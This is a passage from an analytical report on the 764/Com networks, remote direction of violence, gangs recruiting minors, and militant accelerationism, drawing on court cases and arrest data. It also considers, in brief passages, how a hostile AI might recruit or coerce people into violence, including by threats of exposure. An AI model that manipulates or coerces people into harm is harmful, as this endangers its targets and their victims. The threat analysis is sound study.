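The second phase of the Southport inquiry, due to report in spring 2027, is considering alternatives. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement*, these include a single agency to monitor children who pose a high risk of serious harm, and a risk assessment tool that all public services could share. A separate agency could monitor these children without describing them as potential terrorists. But it would also create another boundary between agencies, which some teenagers could cross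 as they move between an interest in killing and an interest in causes that justify it.

### Is the behaviour new?

Referrals with a clear, dominant ideology fell from 73% of the total in 2017 to 30% in the year to September 2025, according to the National Audit Office. This could mean that young people's beliefs have changed, that officials record them differently, or that adults refer different people.

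New recording rules explain some details but probably not most of the fall. The Home Office warns that the categories it introduced in 2024 do not match the old ones, so nobody can say how much fascination with violence has grown since 2017. But the new categories mostly subdivide people who already lacked a clear ideology. The multiple ideologies category, which is the most likely to have taken people from the Islamist or right-wing counts, makes up only 3% of referrals.

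Children account for more of the long-term change. The Children's Commissioner for England found that referrals of children rose from under 3,000 a year in 2016 to over 4,700 in the year to March 2025, and that almost three quarters of the 2024–25 referrals involved no clear ideology. Many young teenagers have no settled politics, so a programme that receives more of them will record more people without a clear ideology even if teenagers have not changed. Schools also have reason to refer pupils as a precaution. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that schools fear missing something and are "in a state of high alert".

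But children do not explain the recent surge in referrals. In the year to March 2025, referrals from education rose by 12%, while those from the police rose by 37% and from councils by 54%. The proportion involving 11- to 15-year-olds fell from 40% to 36%.

Publicity about the Southport attack fits the timing much better. Total referrals in August 2024, just after the attack, were 66% higher than in August 2023. According to the Home Office table reprinted by The Muslim News, referrals for fascination with violence then rose from 82 in the last quarter of 2024 to 279 in the first quarter of 2025, when the attacker's case came to court. Teenagers' interests are unlikely to have changed that much in three months. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) also attributes the continuing rise in this category to greater awareness of the risk.

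The extra referrals may have been justified even if greater awareness prompted them. Home Office figures imply that panels adopted about a third of the violence-fascination referrals made in the first quarter of 2025, up from about 18% of those made in the previous nine months. If nervous adults had only been reporting more harmless boys, that proportion should have fallen. Either the publicity led people to report dangerous boys they would previously have ignored, or it made panels more willing to adopt the same kind of case. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

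Mahmood told Parliament that the number of young men fascinated by extreme violence is rising. She may be right, but referrals alone cannot show this, because they depend so much on who is there to notice and report concerns. In the summer quarter of 2025, referrals for fascination with violence fell from 286 to 183, and the Home Office suggested this was because schools were on holiday.

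## Who takes part and what they get from it

Arrest records give the best available picture of who takes part in the Com, which Prevent's figures do not show. The researchers who proposed the six-element definition of NVE have counted 295 arrests linked to the Com in 33 countries between February 2020 and May 2026. They used court records, official press releases and other public information.

### Who the police arrest

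Most of the suspects were young men. Among the 229 whose age was known, the median age at arrest was 19 and the mean just over 20. Of the 257 whose sex was known, 94.9% were male. The victims were younger, with a median age of 13, but this figure comes from only 251 victims because most are minors and their details rarely become public.

The researchers recorded 5,375 victims, including at least 22 deaths. The total also counts animals, damaged property and organisations that hackers attacked. The breakdown has changed a good deal since September 2025, when Argentino (2025) published an earlier version of the count in *Beyond the Headlines*.

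| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 194 | 295 |
| Countries | 29 | 33 |
| Victims who died | 14 | 22 |
| Victims of sadistic online extortion | 2,776 | 1,747 |
| Victims of swatting | 1,531 | 1,754 |
| Victims of cybercrime | 646 | 1,633 |
| Animals harmed | 43 | 143 |
| Properties damaged | 28 | 76 |
| Total, including a few perpetrators in 2025 | 5,040 | 5,375 |

Swatting and cybercrime make up 63% of the newer total, so most recorded victims did not suffer the kind of abuse 764 is notorious for. The number of extortion victims fell by more than 1,000 between the two editions, even though arrests rose by half. The researchers probably changed what they counted, since the earlier figure explicitly included coerced self-harm too. Either way, the extortion figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the abuse.

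The newer edition also weakens Argentino's 2025 claim that both offenders and victims were getting younger every year. The median age at arrest rose from 20 in 2020 to 22 in 2022, fell to 18 in 2023, and was 19 in both 2025 and early 2026. The median age of victims has moved between 11.5 and 16 without a clear direction.

Many offenders are missing from the count. Courts often seal cases that involve minors or child abuse material, and some countries do not publish court records. In 65 of the first 194 cases, Argentino had little information because of the suspect's age or restrictions on the records. Police forces also differ in whether they connect a crime to the Com. The missing cases probably include many of the youngest offenders, which makes the recorded group look older than the real one. Using age at arrest also makes offenders look older, because most had been active for years before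 the police caught them.

The data may also understate the share of women and girls. If a girl and a boy are both blackmailed into extorting others, the police might see the girl as a victim and the boy as a suspect. The data cannot show how often this happens.

### Offenders who were also victims

The count classifies people by their legal status at arrest, so a teenager whom 764 members blackmailed into hurting others appears only as an offender. The researchers believe that in a meaningful number of cases the offender is also a victim, but they did not try to measure how many.

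The groups' use of blackmail makes the overlap likely. A teenager under threat can reduce the pressure and gain some standing by finding another victim. Argentino adds that people often arrive with earlier trauma and come to see harming others as a way to survive in a hostile world. He thinks they stay because the group meets needs that matter more to them than the harm it does.

This makes it hard to sort members into the willing and the coerced. The same person may fear exposure, enjoy the attention and have no other friends, and which of these matters most may change over time.

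### How members earn standing

Clout starts to matter before someone joins. A newcomer usually has to commit a crime, record it and give the recording to the group. Some groups accept either several minor crimes or one serious one. The recording proves he is willing and gives the group something to advertise. It also lets other members blackmail him if he later wants to leave.

Leaders partly determine which crimes these groups expect of their members. ISD's *From sextortion to violence* (2025) attributes the earlier emphasis on sexual abuse material to Nepal, Varagiannis and a few other prominent members. After the two men were arrested, according to ISD, younger leaders who cared more about violence gained influence. Some 764-affiliated groups then began to require vandalism, arson or attacks for entry. In Wisconsin, police arrested a 12-year-old boy over three vehicle fires in May and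 June 2025. One of these groups claimed that a member set the fires, and it used footage of them in its promotional videos.

ISD concluded that American members were turning towards violence in general, but it based this on only four incidents in 2025. In one of them, the alleged Oregon mall plot, ISD could not tell what part the chat group had played. The change in entry requirements is better evidence because it shows directly what newcomers had to do.

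After joining, members keep recordings and victims' personal details in archives they call "lorebooks". Infobae's *Se declara culpable el líder de la red "764"* (2026), a Spanish-language report on Nepal's guilty plea, describes members collecting and trading these archives and using them to recruit others or keep their rank. People who met the group's demands rose in rank, and the group shut out those who refused. A senior Justice Department official quoted by IANS said Nepal treated victims' suffering "as currency to be traded among his co-conspirators".

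Argentino writes that in these circles actions "hold little value without an audience", which helps explain why members livestream their crimes or edit them into videos. The audience also values some acts more than others. Killing someone brings the most status, according to the researchers who counted the arrests. The New Zealand court reporter Ric Stevens cites another ISD report, which found that younger victims bring an abuser more status. That may partly explain why the median victim is 13.

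Members compete for rank, so their standing is insecure. ISD describes constant one-upmanship in which members can advance only through greater displays of sadism and violence. An act counts for less once others have matched it. In one Swedish case, a group rejected a boy's vandalism and demanded that he attack a person. The risk of arrest can also bring prestige, so the threat of punishment may deter members less than the authorities expect. Members competing this way can become much more violent without changing their beliefs.

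### Leaders, propagandists, extorters and followers

Members' motives vary with what they do for the group. The researchers who counted the arrests distinguish four roles, although people move between them and can hold several at once.

Leaders found groups, set the rules, and direct or commission harm. Many seem to want power and fame. Cadenhead admitted to investigators that people in his group extorted others for money and for power over them. CyberScoop's *764 splinter group leader sentenced to 40 years in jail* reports that the jailed 8884 administrator acted to gain notoriety. A leader already has the rank that others compete for, but he can lose it if his group stops producing material that impresses its rivals.

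Propagandists make videos and graphics in the group's name and urge others to act. Their reward is often praise and seeing others copy their work. Extortionists find victims, win their trust and then coerce them. They gain material to trade and control over the victim, and some also want money or sexual gratification.

Directed followers, who are often minors, carry out acts that others demand. Some hope to be accepted, while others mainly want the threats to stop. Although they may have the least interest in the result, they often take the greatest risks, because a follower who attacks someone in the street is much easier to identify than the person who told him to.

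The published count does not break down the 295 people by role. This is a serious gap for anyone estimating motive, because the same total could describe a few leaders with many frightened followers or a network in which most people took part eagerly.

### What two courts accepted and rejected

Defendants often say they were lonely, the group gave them somewhere to belong, and other members forced them to offend. Judges in Britain and New Zealand have examined these claims in detail and believed what defendants said about loneliness and status more than what they said about force.

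Cameron Finnigan was 18 and lived with his adoptive parents in England during his five months in 764. He belonged to a group chat with at least 14 members, and there was no evidence that he had met any of them. He pleaded guilty to encouraging suicide, possessing a document useful to terrorists, possessing indecent images of children, and two counts of criminal damage. In January 2025 he received six years in prison, with an extended period of supervision.

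The judge in *R v Cameron Finnigan*, Jay (2025), accepted that Finnigan had a difficult childhood, and noted that he was bullied and dropped out of school early. Mental health professionals had worried about his isolation, and Jay thought this isolation might begin to explain why he became involved with 764. Jay also accepted that the group gave him purpose and belonging, and that he had exaggerated some of his claims to other members.

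Finnigan had told the police that others dragged him into 764 against his will, but Jay rejected this. The messages showed that he made propaganda, boasted that his was the best, and urged others to do "serious" things. When a young woman told him that she wanted to kill herself, he encouraged her to do it on camera. He told the inner circle's chat that he might have found someone who would die for them, and three minutes later sent them a video of her hurting herself. There was no evidence that she acted on his encouragement. She had raised suicide herself, and their contact was fairly brief, but he had immediately seen her distress as something to show the group.

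Finnigan told a psychiatrist that he had offended to keep his status and his only friendships. She thought this could have been true at first, but that he later became much more active and self-directed. She considered other motives possible, including anger, low self-esteem, and a fascination with using violence against people he felt had slighted him. Her account suggests that someone can join for company and later develop other reasons for hurting people.

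The New Zealand defendant, Ronndog Keefe, put more of the blame on the group. He said a member of 764 invited him to join after he posted a short clip of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack on a gaming server. *Hawke’s Bay man deemed a ‘national security threat’* (Stevens, 2025) reports his claim that members soon asked him to distribute a degrading image of a young person and threatened to publish his personal details when he refused. He said he then distributed abuse material for almost two years because he was afraid of them.

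Judge Richard Earwaker called this explanation "simply not credible", for reasons Stevens describes. Keefe had used 24 email addresses to keep distributing the material, which suggested interest rather than fear. He had not mentioned any threats during a four-hour interview with investigators. He had also deceived a 13-year-old girl into sending him sexual images, and the judge concluded that he did this for his own gratification. In December 2025 Earwaker jailed him for five years and four months.

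The psychological reports in the case suggested instead that Keefe offended because it brought him standing online and made him feel powerful. His own lawyer said that 764 gave him a purpose and a level of "kudos" he could not get in real life. Keefe said in court that he wanted to be an "edge lord", someone who posts shocking material.

These judgments don't show that coercion is rare. Both men were adults who had pleaded guilty and had an obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure on them. Children with stronger claims are more likely to have their cases sealed, or never to face charges. Earwaker's finding also concerned why Keefe carried on for so long. Someone may still have threatened him at the start, and Stevens thinks Keefe's general account of how he became involved is not wholly implausible.

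### Is the ideology only for display?

Swastikas and Satanic symbols are common in 764 material, and US prosecutors say the network has ideological aims. In *Nihilistic Violent Extremist Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison in San Antonio*, a press release about the 8884 administrator, the US Department of Justice wrote that such extremists "share accelerationist goals that include social unrest". When Nepal pleaded guilty, prosecutors said that 764 had harmed people as part of "an organized ideology promoting chaos and societal destabilization", according to The Pulse of NH.

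Argentino thinks ideology is usually secondary. He observed the Com for three and a half years and has read court records, manifestos and more than 1,100 chat logs. In his account, people typically adopt extremist language after they enter these circles, and use it to justify what they do out of grievance or for status. Who belongs to the groups supports his view, because a group that took neo-Nazi doctrine seriously would be unlikely to accept members who are not white. 764 does not restrict membership by race or require a particular faith, and members of these groups who are not white also use Nazi symbols.

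The prosecutors' statements are weaker evidence of members' motives than they seem. They describe what the network promotes, which may differ from what a member wants. The charges against Nepal and the 8884 administrator did not require a court to decide whether either man wanted society to collapse. Prosecutors also have a reason to mention such a goal, since the FBI's definition of NVE includes one.

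Jay's remarks deserve more weight because Finnigan had admitted a terrorism offence. Jay described 764 as a Satanic, far-right group that encourages violence building up to possible mass-casualty attacks. The pre-sentence report found that Finnigan had an ideological commitment to Satanism, and also mentioned the thrill he got from taking part. But Jay found only that Finnigan had terrorist "connections or motivations", which leaves open how much he believed.

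Argentino's evidence is also limited because people in these groups joke, lie and perform for one another, so an observer can mistake a sincere belief for a pose as easily as the reverse. He puts hatred of humanity at the core of NVE but argues that clout drives the Com, and he does not fully explain how the two fit together. Perhaps contempt for people makes cruelty acceptable to members, and the wish for status determines who goes furthest. He calls his framework of motives experimental and has not established which signs matter most.

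Ideology can matter even when it is not the main motive. Police said that Keefe wanted to carry out a mass stabbing for notoriety, and court documents say he wanted to copy well-known attackers. But he planned to kill Muslim men, and his diary described his cause in religious and patriotic terms. Even if he wanted to attack for fame, his prejudice explains his choice of targets.

### Wanting recognition and wanting collapse

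The evidence suggests that most members mainly want recognition from their peers, though no one has published a breakdown of the 295 people by motive. Much of the harm that earns clout, such as making one girl injure herself in front of a private chat, does nothing to bring down society and makes sense only as a way to impress the people watching. Members also record their crimes, but this is weaker evidence of that motive because committed terrorists also film attacks to inspire others.

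Someone who truly wanted society to collapse could be satisfied by damage no one traced to him, but a person who wants clout needs others to know what he did and to be around afterwards to admire it. Such a person can still be extremely dangerous. Keefe intended to die in his attack, so he must have cared about a reputation he would not live to enjoy.

A believer in collapse has some reason to continue even if his friends lose interest, while someone who wants recognition will tend to do whatever his group currently rewards, as the shift in 764's entry requirements suggests. Someone seeking recognition would be unlikely to knowingly ally with a hostile AI, but he might carry out a task for it if he thought that would impress his friends.

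## How violence is directed from a distance

On 17 September 2026 a district court in Umeå, northern Sweden, sentenced an 18-year-old to ten years and six months in prison for crimes he committed over the internet. These included his part in a 14-year-old boy's stabbing of an 82-year-old man in Hässelby, a suburb of Stockholm hundreds of kilometres away. Few court findings bear so directly on remote direction, which means getting a person one has never met to commit an act.

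### The Umeå verdict

Prosecutors had charged the man with 77 offences in several countries, according to The News' *Sweden charges teen for promoting violent acts online* (2026). DV's *Unglingur framdi tugi alvarlegra glæpa í fjölda landa* (2026) reports that the court convicted him of about 40, all committed when he was between 15 and 17. He denied them all. A forensic psychiatric examination found that he had no serious mental disorder at the time. The prosecutor, Jenny Östling, said she would have asked for life imprisonment if an adult had done the same things.

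*Ung man döms till fängelse för grova brott över internet* (Karpmyr, 2026) reports that the court decided the main legal question by ruling that someone can commit a violent crime without ever being near the victim. The Swedish Supreme Court had already upheld convictions for sexual offences committed over the internet, and the presiding judge, Hans Sundberg, saw no reason to treat violence differently. The reasoning also applies when an offender gets victims to injure themselves, as this defendant did with a person in Germany.

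Press accounts disagree about his exact offences. Vísir's *Glæpahópurinn 764* lists two attempted murders of the person in Germany and, separately, directing and aiding the attack in Hässelby. DV counts Hässelby as one of the two attempted murders. Enikos' *Σουηδία* (2026) describes the Hässelby conviction as complicity, which fits Vísir's version better.

The difference matters because Swedish law separates instigating a crime from aiding it, and a court can convict someone of aiding an attack without finding that the attack depended on that person's help. If the conviction was for aiding, it establishes that the man took part from a distance, but not that he caused the stabbing. His lawyer said the court had made mistakes and that it was not fully clear what had happened in some of the incidents. In the week of the verdict, she had not decided whether to appeal.

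### The stabbings in Hässelby and Borås

The Hässelby attack is the livestreamed Stockholm stabbing of September 2024 discussed earlier. The Umeå defendant was the older member whom the boy accused of blackmailing him. The boy also said the defendant had told him to go ahead because someone his age would face no serious consequences. This was roughly true, since Swedish courts could not punish a child under 15 and could only hold a special hearing to establish whether he had done it.

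However, *The Nordic Front of '764'* (Balle, 2026) reports that the boy had attacked a woman in her fifties two months earlier and had carried out six other attacks, all filmed. He ran several Swedish 764 channels and allegedly led the local chapter of No Lives Matter. On this account, the Umeå defendant may only have encouraged a boy who was already attacking strangers. But 8 Sidor's *Man gjorde brott på internet* (2026) says the court found that the defendant got the boy to stab two people. If the woman was the other victim, the defendant's influence may go back to the first known stabbing.

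On 4 January 2025 another 14-year-old stabbed a 55-year-old woman who was walking her dog in Borås, in south-western Sweden. She survived life-threatening injuries. He streamed the attack, and police arrested him the same evening after tips about the stream. He was the boy whose earlier vandalism had not satisfied the group he wanted to join. He told police that people he had met online had pressured him and that viewers had urged him on during the attack. According to Balle, he also claimed that he and his family had been threatened, but the authorities believed he had acted out of his own conviction. A district court found in May 2025 that he had committed the act but did not class it as attempted murder, and an appeal court agreed in July.

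Four pressures, or levers, recur in these accounts. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Lever | Hässelby | Borås |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of exposure or harm | Attacker's own account | Attacker's own account, which the authorities doubted |
| Promise of membership | Already belonged to the group | Chat records show the group demanding a human target |
| Live audience | Court found that the defendant followed the attack online | Attacker said that viewers urged him on |
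| Reassurance about punishment | Attacker's own account | Not reported |

Of these pressures, only the live audience in Hässelby is supported by a reported court finding. The attackers' claims about blackmail and reassurance are plausible, but each boy had a reason to shift the blame. The courts had to decide who did what, and they could do that without deciding which pressure mattered most.

There is better evidence that threats make victims hurt themselves than that threats make them attack others. According to court records, the Umeå defendant forced a Swedish child to self-harm by threatening to expose the child at school. Fear alone may not be enough to make someone attack a stranger, because an attack is risky and a frightened child could go to a parent or the police instead. In both stabbings, the attacker had already found something he wanted in the group, and the Hässelby boy had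 spent two or three years in it.

### The trial in Hamburg

A court in Hamburg is considering whether a man murdered a 13-year-old American boy who killed himself in January 2022. The accused was then 16 and living in Hamburg, and prosecutors do not claim that he was ever near the boy. They allege that he was part of 764, sought out vulnerable children online, made them emotionally dependent on him and then coerced them. His lawyers reject the murder charge. The trial opened behind closed doors in January 2026, with hearings scheduled until December.

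Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so encouraging it is not normally a crime either. To prove murder, prosecutors have to show that the boy was not acting freely and that the accused in effect used him as the instrument of his own death. This is close to asking whether someone can take control of another person's decision online. A conviction would therefore be stronger evidence of control than a Swedish conviction for aiding, but only of control over a distressed child's self-harm. It would provide little evidence about whether the same methods could make someone attack a third person.

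### Gangs that hire minors

Nordic criminal gangs also get teenagers to attack strangers, often by advertising the jobs on messaging apps. They offer money rather than status in a chat group, though some recruits probably want both.

On 16 November 2026 a Danish court convicted a Swedish boy of attempted murder. He was 15 years and two months old when he agreed to travel to Denmark to kill someone. He had run away from home, and his school had expelled him. B.T.'s *Hidtil yngste svenske dreng idømmes fem et halvt år for drabsforsøg* (2026) reports that he received a sentence of five and a half years, and that the police never established whom he was supposed to kill or where. He spent three days in a flat outside Copenhagen, where he received a loaded pistol, a mask and gloves. Jyllands-Posten's *Svensk dreng kendes skyldig i sag om bestilling af drab* (2026) adds that someone had also obtained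 an electric bicycle. A 29-year-old man living in Denmark, who found the flat and bought the boy's food, received a seven-year sentence.

The court punished the helper more heavily partly because of the boy's age, but the help was also substantial. A 15-year-old runaway could hardly have obtained a pistol and a place to stay in a foreign country by himself. Other cases look similar. Sveriges Domstolar (2024), the Swedish court service, summarised a judgment on a series of commissioned shootings in which one teenager had carried out three murders and seven attempted murders, and another had instigated all of them. The court found that none could have happened without what two helpers did before and after. Ynet News' *Sweden* (2025) reports that the people convicted over a 2024 shooting at the Gothenburg offices of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems included some who had recruited a young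 teenager, supplied the gun or planned the attack.

People who order attacks from a distance often don't get the attack they asked for. In October 2025, a 13-year-old shot six people on a street of bars in Gävle, Sweden. Omni's *Tingsrätten* (2026) reports that he is thought to have received instructions and support from people linked to Foxtrot, a Swedish gang network, but that none of the six is believed to have been the intended target. He said he had deliberately aimed low, and the court classed the shooting as serious assault rather than attempted murder because nobody had proved that he meant to kill. In Helsinki, a court found that two Swedes had been paid to come to Finland and shoot a person in a particular flat over a drug debt. The flat they hit was the home of a family with no part in the dispute, according to MTV Uutiset.

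Such mistakes matter much less to someone who only wants violence to happen than to a gang with one enemy in mind. Attacks on random victims, like those in Hässelby and Borås, are therefore easier to direct from a distance than the planned killing of a particular person.

In one of the few published sets of arrest figures, Europol, the EU's police agency, said in December 2025 that a task force on violence for hire had made 193 arrests in its first six months. They included 63 people suspected of carrying out or planning attacks, 40 who had helped them, 84 recruiters and six who had ordered the violence. The last group could be small because a few people order most of the attacks, or because those who order them are the hardest to catch. Either way, these networks use many people between the customer and the attacker.

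### Virtual planners and recruited saboteurs

In the mid-2010s, Islamic State members in Syria and Iraq, whom researchers call virtual planners, coached sympathisers abroad through encrypted messages. Hughes, the terrorism researcher quoted earlier, and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens counted 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight involved contact with a virtual planner. Most of the eight ended with an arrest or a death before the intended attack. In the best-known exception, two men opened fire outside an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. They wounded a security guard, and police killed them both.

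Some of the attacks directed by European planners were deadlier. In July 2016 two 19-year-olds killed a priest in his church in Normandy. They had met in person only days before, and both had been in touch online with Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State. A planner could therefore connect two strangers who each lacked an accomplice.

Unlike the Swedish boys, most of these attackers had adopted the cause before a planner contacted them, and some had gone looking for a planner. The planner helped them choose a target, gave advice or kept up their resolve, but did not have to supply a reason to kill. Islamic State also offered recruits the chance to have a feared organisation claim their attack.

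Sabotage linked to Russia needs much less commitment. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that stored goods for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British drug dealer, had arranged the attack with a Telegram contact linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and found the men to carry it out. The contact then complained that they had acted too soon and without approval. Earl pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 17 years. In May 2024 a 17-year-old Ukrainian planted a device that set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius, Lithuania. Prosecutors said he had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW. A court sentenced him to three years and four months.

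Belief and belonging played little part in either case. A recruit who only wants payment does not need to know which government he is working for, so he can be an unwitting helper. Payment also gives the contact little control over a recruit. In the early London fire, the contact could withhold payment from Earl but could not stop him or the people he had hired.

In these cases, the person giving orders seems to have the most success when the recruit already wants something the act will bring him. An Islamic State sympathiser wants to serve a cause and a hired teenager wants money, while a boy in 764 may want his friends' approval. There is no clear case among them of anyone talking a contented person with no such wish into attacking a stranger.

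### What the directors supplied besides messages

The Hässelby boy and the Umeå defendant dealt with each other online, as did Finnigan and the other members of his 764 chat. Those messages came from people in a group, and the group itself may have added to the messages' influence, so these cases don't show that text alone is enough to direct violence.

The influence of peers is the hardest thing for a single voice to replace. A group rejected the Borås boy's first offering, and an audience later watched him attack. One person saying "do it" is easy to ignore, but a boy who refuses a whole group may lose everyone he talks to. The directors are also close to their recruits in age, and a 16-year-old can say from experience what the group admires. Bjørn Ihler, who founded a security company that studies extremism, described the phenomenon as young people recruiting other young people, according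 to HotNews.ro's *Adolescent suedez, condamnat la peste 10 ani de închisoare*.

Shared history matters too, although nobody has measured how much. After two or three years in the same chats, members know one another's fears and what each has already done. A stranger would have to learn these things or convince the recruit that he already knew them.

Someone who has a compromising image of a child and a list of the child's classmates can threaten to send them the image, and can do it from anywhere with a few clicks. But a threat to hurt the child's family works only if the child believes that somebody can come to the house. Members of the Com do sometimes hire people to attack homes, which makes the threat believable.

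Gangs and hostile states also provide money, and often weapons or a place to stay. They can arrange these by message, but each requires another person to act. The gang cases therefore show that remote direction can involve more people than a single recruit, but also that each additional helper may fail, refuse or talk to the police.

An AI system would face no obvious physical obstacle to chatting with people or threatening to expose them. Starting from nothing, it would have more difficulty gaining a reputation among teenagers or making a threat of violence believable. People have acted on what they took to be orders from chatbots, usually without a group around them, so a peer group may be helpful but not strictly necessary.

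### The attempts that leave no record

Almost everything known about directing violence from a distance comes from cases where someone complied. A teenager who blocks a blackmailer or ignores an advertisement for a killing usually leaves nothing for a court to examine. Court records therefore may not show whether a director persuades one in three of the people he contacts or one in 300.

A few failed attempts do reach the courts. In April 2024, five months before the Hässelby attack, a Swedish court convicted the Umeå defendant of urging a 13-year-old boy to injure and kill himself. The attempt failed, and the court gave the defendant seven months of youth supervision. He went on to direct others. Finnigan's conviction for encouraging suicide also followed an attempt that apparently failed.

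Conviction figures can also hide refusals. The boy in the Danish case said nobody had told him much about the plan because he had not accepted the killing, and his lawyer said he had changed his mind, but the court convicted him. If he was telling the truth, official figures count someone who might never have fired as an attempted murderer. The Gävle boy said he aimed low, which, if true, would mean he only partly obeyed. Both boys had an obvious reason to say these things.

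The cases are consistent with a very low true rate of success. At a low rate, a director would be unlikely to get any particular person to attack, or to be able to rely on anyone at a set time. A low rate offers less protection against a director who can contact thousands of people and does not care which of them agrees.

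## Militant accelerationism and the wish for collapse

Militant accelerationists want society to collapse so that an order they prefer can replace it. Whether one of them would knowingly help a hostile AI depends on what he expects the collapse to achieve.

The argument for the doctrine runs roughly as follows:

- The present order is rotten, and politics cannot reform it.
- It depends on stability, so disorder weakens it.
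- Violence breeds disorder, especially when it turns people who already distrust each other into enemies.
- Once the order falls, a better one can take its place.

Most militant accelerationists want collapse to lead to a whites-only state. The Accelerationism Research Consortium's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* defines the term without mentioning race, as tactics and strategies that worsen existing social divisions, often through violence, and so hasten collapse. The consortium treats neofascism as the dominant current among several. Cooter notes in *When the Means are the End* that the movement can bring together even contradictory ideologies, presumably because people can agree on destroying the present order without agreeing on what should replace it.

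The argument is weakest in assuming that collapse would produce the order accelerationists want. If a state fails, power may go to whoever has the most weapons and food, which is unlikely to be a few scattered neo-Nazis. The claim that violence weakens the state is also doubtful. After the 2019 Christchurch attack, which accelerationists still celebrate, New Zealand's government stayed in control and tightened its gun laws within weeks.

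Such failures do not seem to discourage believers much. According to *Behind the Skull Mask* (Kriner, Barbarossa and colleagues, 2024), believers think the collapse has already begun. An attack then only has to speed it up, and a believer can take almost any later crisis as a sign that it did.

### From James Mason to Terrorgram

The modern doctrine comes largely from James Mason, an American neo-Nazi active since the 1960s. In the 1980s he wrote a newsletter called *Siege*, which later became a book. The book found a new audience in the 2010s through Iron March, a neo-Nazi web forum, and researchers now call the revived doctrine "Siege Culture". Canada listed Mason as a terrorist entity in 2021.

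Atomwaffen Division, the best-known group to come out of Iron March, promoted a decentralised form of accelerationism. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *Violent Neo-Nazi Ideology at the Heart of San Diego Attack* links it to five murders in the United States and says it disbanded in 2020. Some members continued under another name. Britain and Canada banned Atomwaffen in 2021. In August 2025 a US judge sentenced its founder, Brandon Russell, to 20 years in prison for conspiring to attack the power grid around Baltimore.

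The Base, which the American Rinaldo Nazzaro founded in 2018, tried to prepare small cells for the collapse it expected. Britain and Canada banned it in 2021, but it still exists, and analysts at ISD have described a resurgence.

The Terrorgram Collective worked mainly as a publisher on the messaging service Telegram. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, it released three main publications between 2021 and 2022, all promoting militant accelerationism. Britain banned the collective in April 2024, and US authorities arrested core members that September. The State Department designated it a terrorist group in January 2025, and Canada listed it as one that December.

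Bans and arrests have weakened these organisations more than their doctrine. Recorded Future's *Iran War’s Secondary Effects Shape 2026 US Violent Extremism* forecasts that accelerationist texts will keep driving plots for mass killing and sabotage, even though the groups have fragmented. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the forecast fits the San Diego attack, whose perpetrators admired groups they had never belonged to.

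### How the tradition reached the Com

Three groups connect this tradition to the Com. The oldest is the Order of Nine Angles (O9A), which began in Britain, combines Nazism with Satanism, and consists mostly of independent cells. An American cell, Tempel ov Blood, is known for infiltrating neo-fascist groups and urging their members to commit violence. It also published books full of extreme abuse, and researchers think its aim was to harden readers to cruelty. CREST's *Siege Culture and Accelerationism in the UK* reports that O9A ideas have featured in Siege Culture since 2017 and have caused splits, evidently because many neo-Nazis did not want them.

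Maniac Murder Cult began in Dnipro, Ukraine, in the late 2010s and spread to Russia. Researchers who reviewed 38 of its videos counted 33 separate attacks in Dnipro. To join, a person has to commit a crime and record it. Leaders then award points for further acts and expel members who repeatedly score too low. The group's texts promote Nazism as the most hateful ideology and Satanism as the most hateful religion, but its followers' belief in either is often shallow.

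This system would have been familiar to people from 764, who were already competing for clout by recording harm. No Lives Matter, which grew out of the 764 network, became Maniac Murder Cult's English-language hub and had similar entry requirements. By April 2024, No Lives Matter was recruiting from the more extreme parts of 764 and from accelerationist circles. After it broke with 764, it named Maniac Murder Cult as one of its two remaining allies. Outsiders cannot verify these alliances, and some people may claim them for the prestige.

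Vision of Humanity's *The Nihilistic Violent Extremist Ecosystem* goes further and says that 764, No Lives Matter and Maniac Murder Cult all share militant accelerationism. This claim is easier to defend for the last two, whose texts call for collapse, than for 764. A way of earning rank through recorded violence clearly passed between the three groups, and a teenager could adopt it without reading Mason.

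### The Chkhikvishvili case

Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian leader of Maniac Murder Cult, travelled to Brooklyn in June 2022. From that July he repeatedly encouraged people, mostly over Telegram, to commit violence for the group. In November 2023 he began pressing one of them, an undercover FBI employee, to carry out bombings and arson. He planned a mass poisoning of racial minorities in New York on New Year's Eve, and in January 2024 changed the target to Jewish children.

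Moldova extradited him in May 2025, and he pleaded guilty that November to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and the poison ricin. On 13 May 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to 15 years in prison. South African Jewish Report's *Neo-Nazi known as ‘Commander Butcher’ gets 15 years over plots targeting Jews* quotes the judge as saying the sentence was for the defendant's calls to action, not his views.

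The Justice Department's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes* says that he also incited attacks elsewhere, citing a stabbing outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey, in August 2024 and a school shooting in Nashville, Tennessee, in January 2025. Writings attributed to the two attackers mentioned him, and the speaker in a recording attributed to the Nashville attacker claimed to be acting for Maniac Murder Cult.

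This is good evidence that he influenced both attackers, but much weaker evidence that he directed them. Both attacks came after his arrest, and his guilty plea covered neither. The person he is known to have coached in detail was working for the FBI, while two people who apparently acted without his instructions stabbed or shot others. His propaganda seems to have done more harm than his attempts to direct people remotely.

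### Collapse as a means and destruction as an end

Racial accelerationists differ from people who want destruction for its own sake because they want survivors to build a white state. A disaster that killed everyone would be a complete defeat for them, but someone who only wanted people gone might consider it a success.

Real people are harder to sort. *San Diego mosque shooting highlights new generation of neo-Nazi accelerationism* (Rai, 2026) describes a spectrum from attackers whose violence follows from white supremacist doctrine to people who borrow its symbols but are mainly seeking notoriety or acting out of hatred of humanity. It places the San Diego attackers nearer the ideological end, though they also took part in online communities that admire school shooters.

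The older accelerationist networks do not want such recruits. They value secrecy, discipline and loyalty to a fixed set of texts, and they tend to see the younger generation as immature and embarrassing. According to Rai, one of the San Diego attackers had probably joined an accelerationist forum, which banned him over his perceived ties to subcultures its members disliked. The younger people still admire the older groups, which have no control over them.

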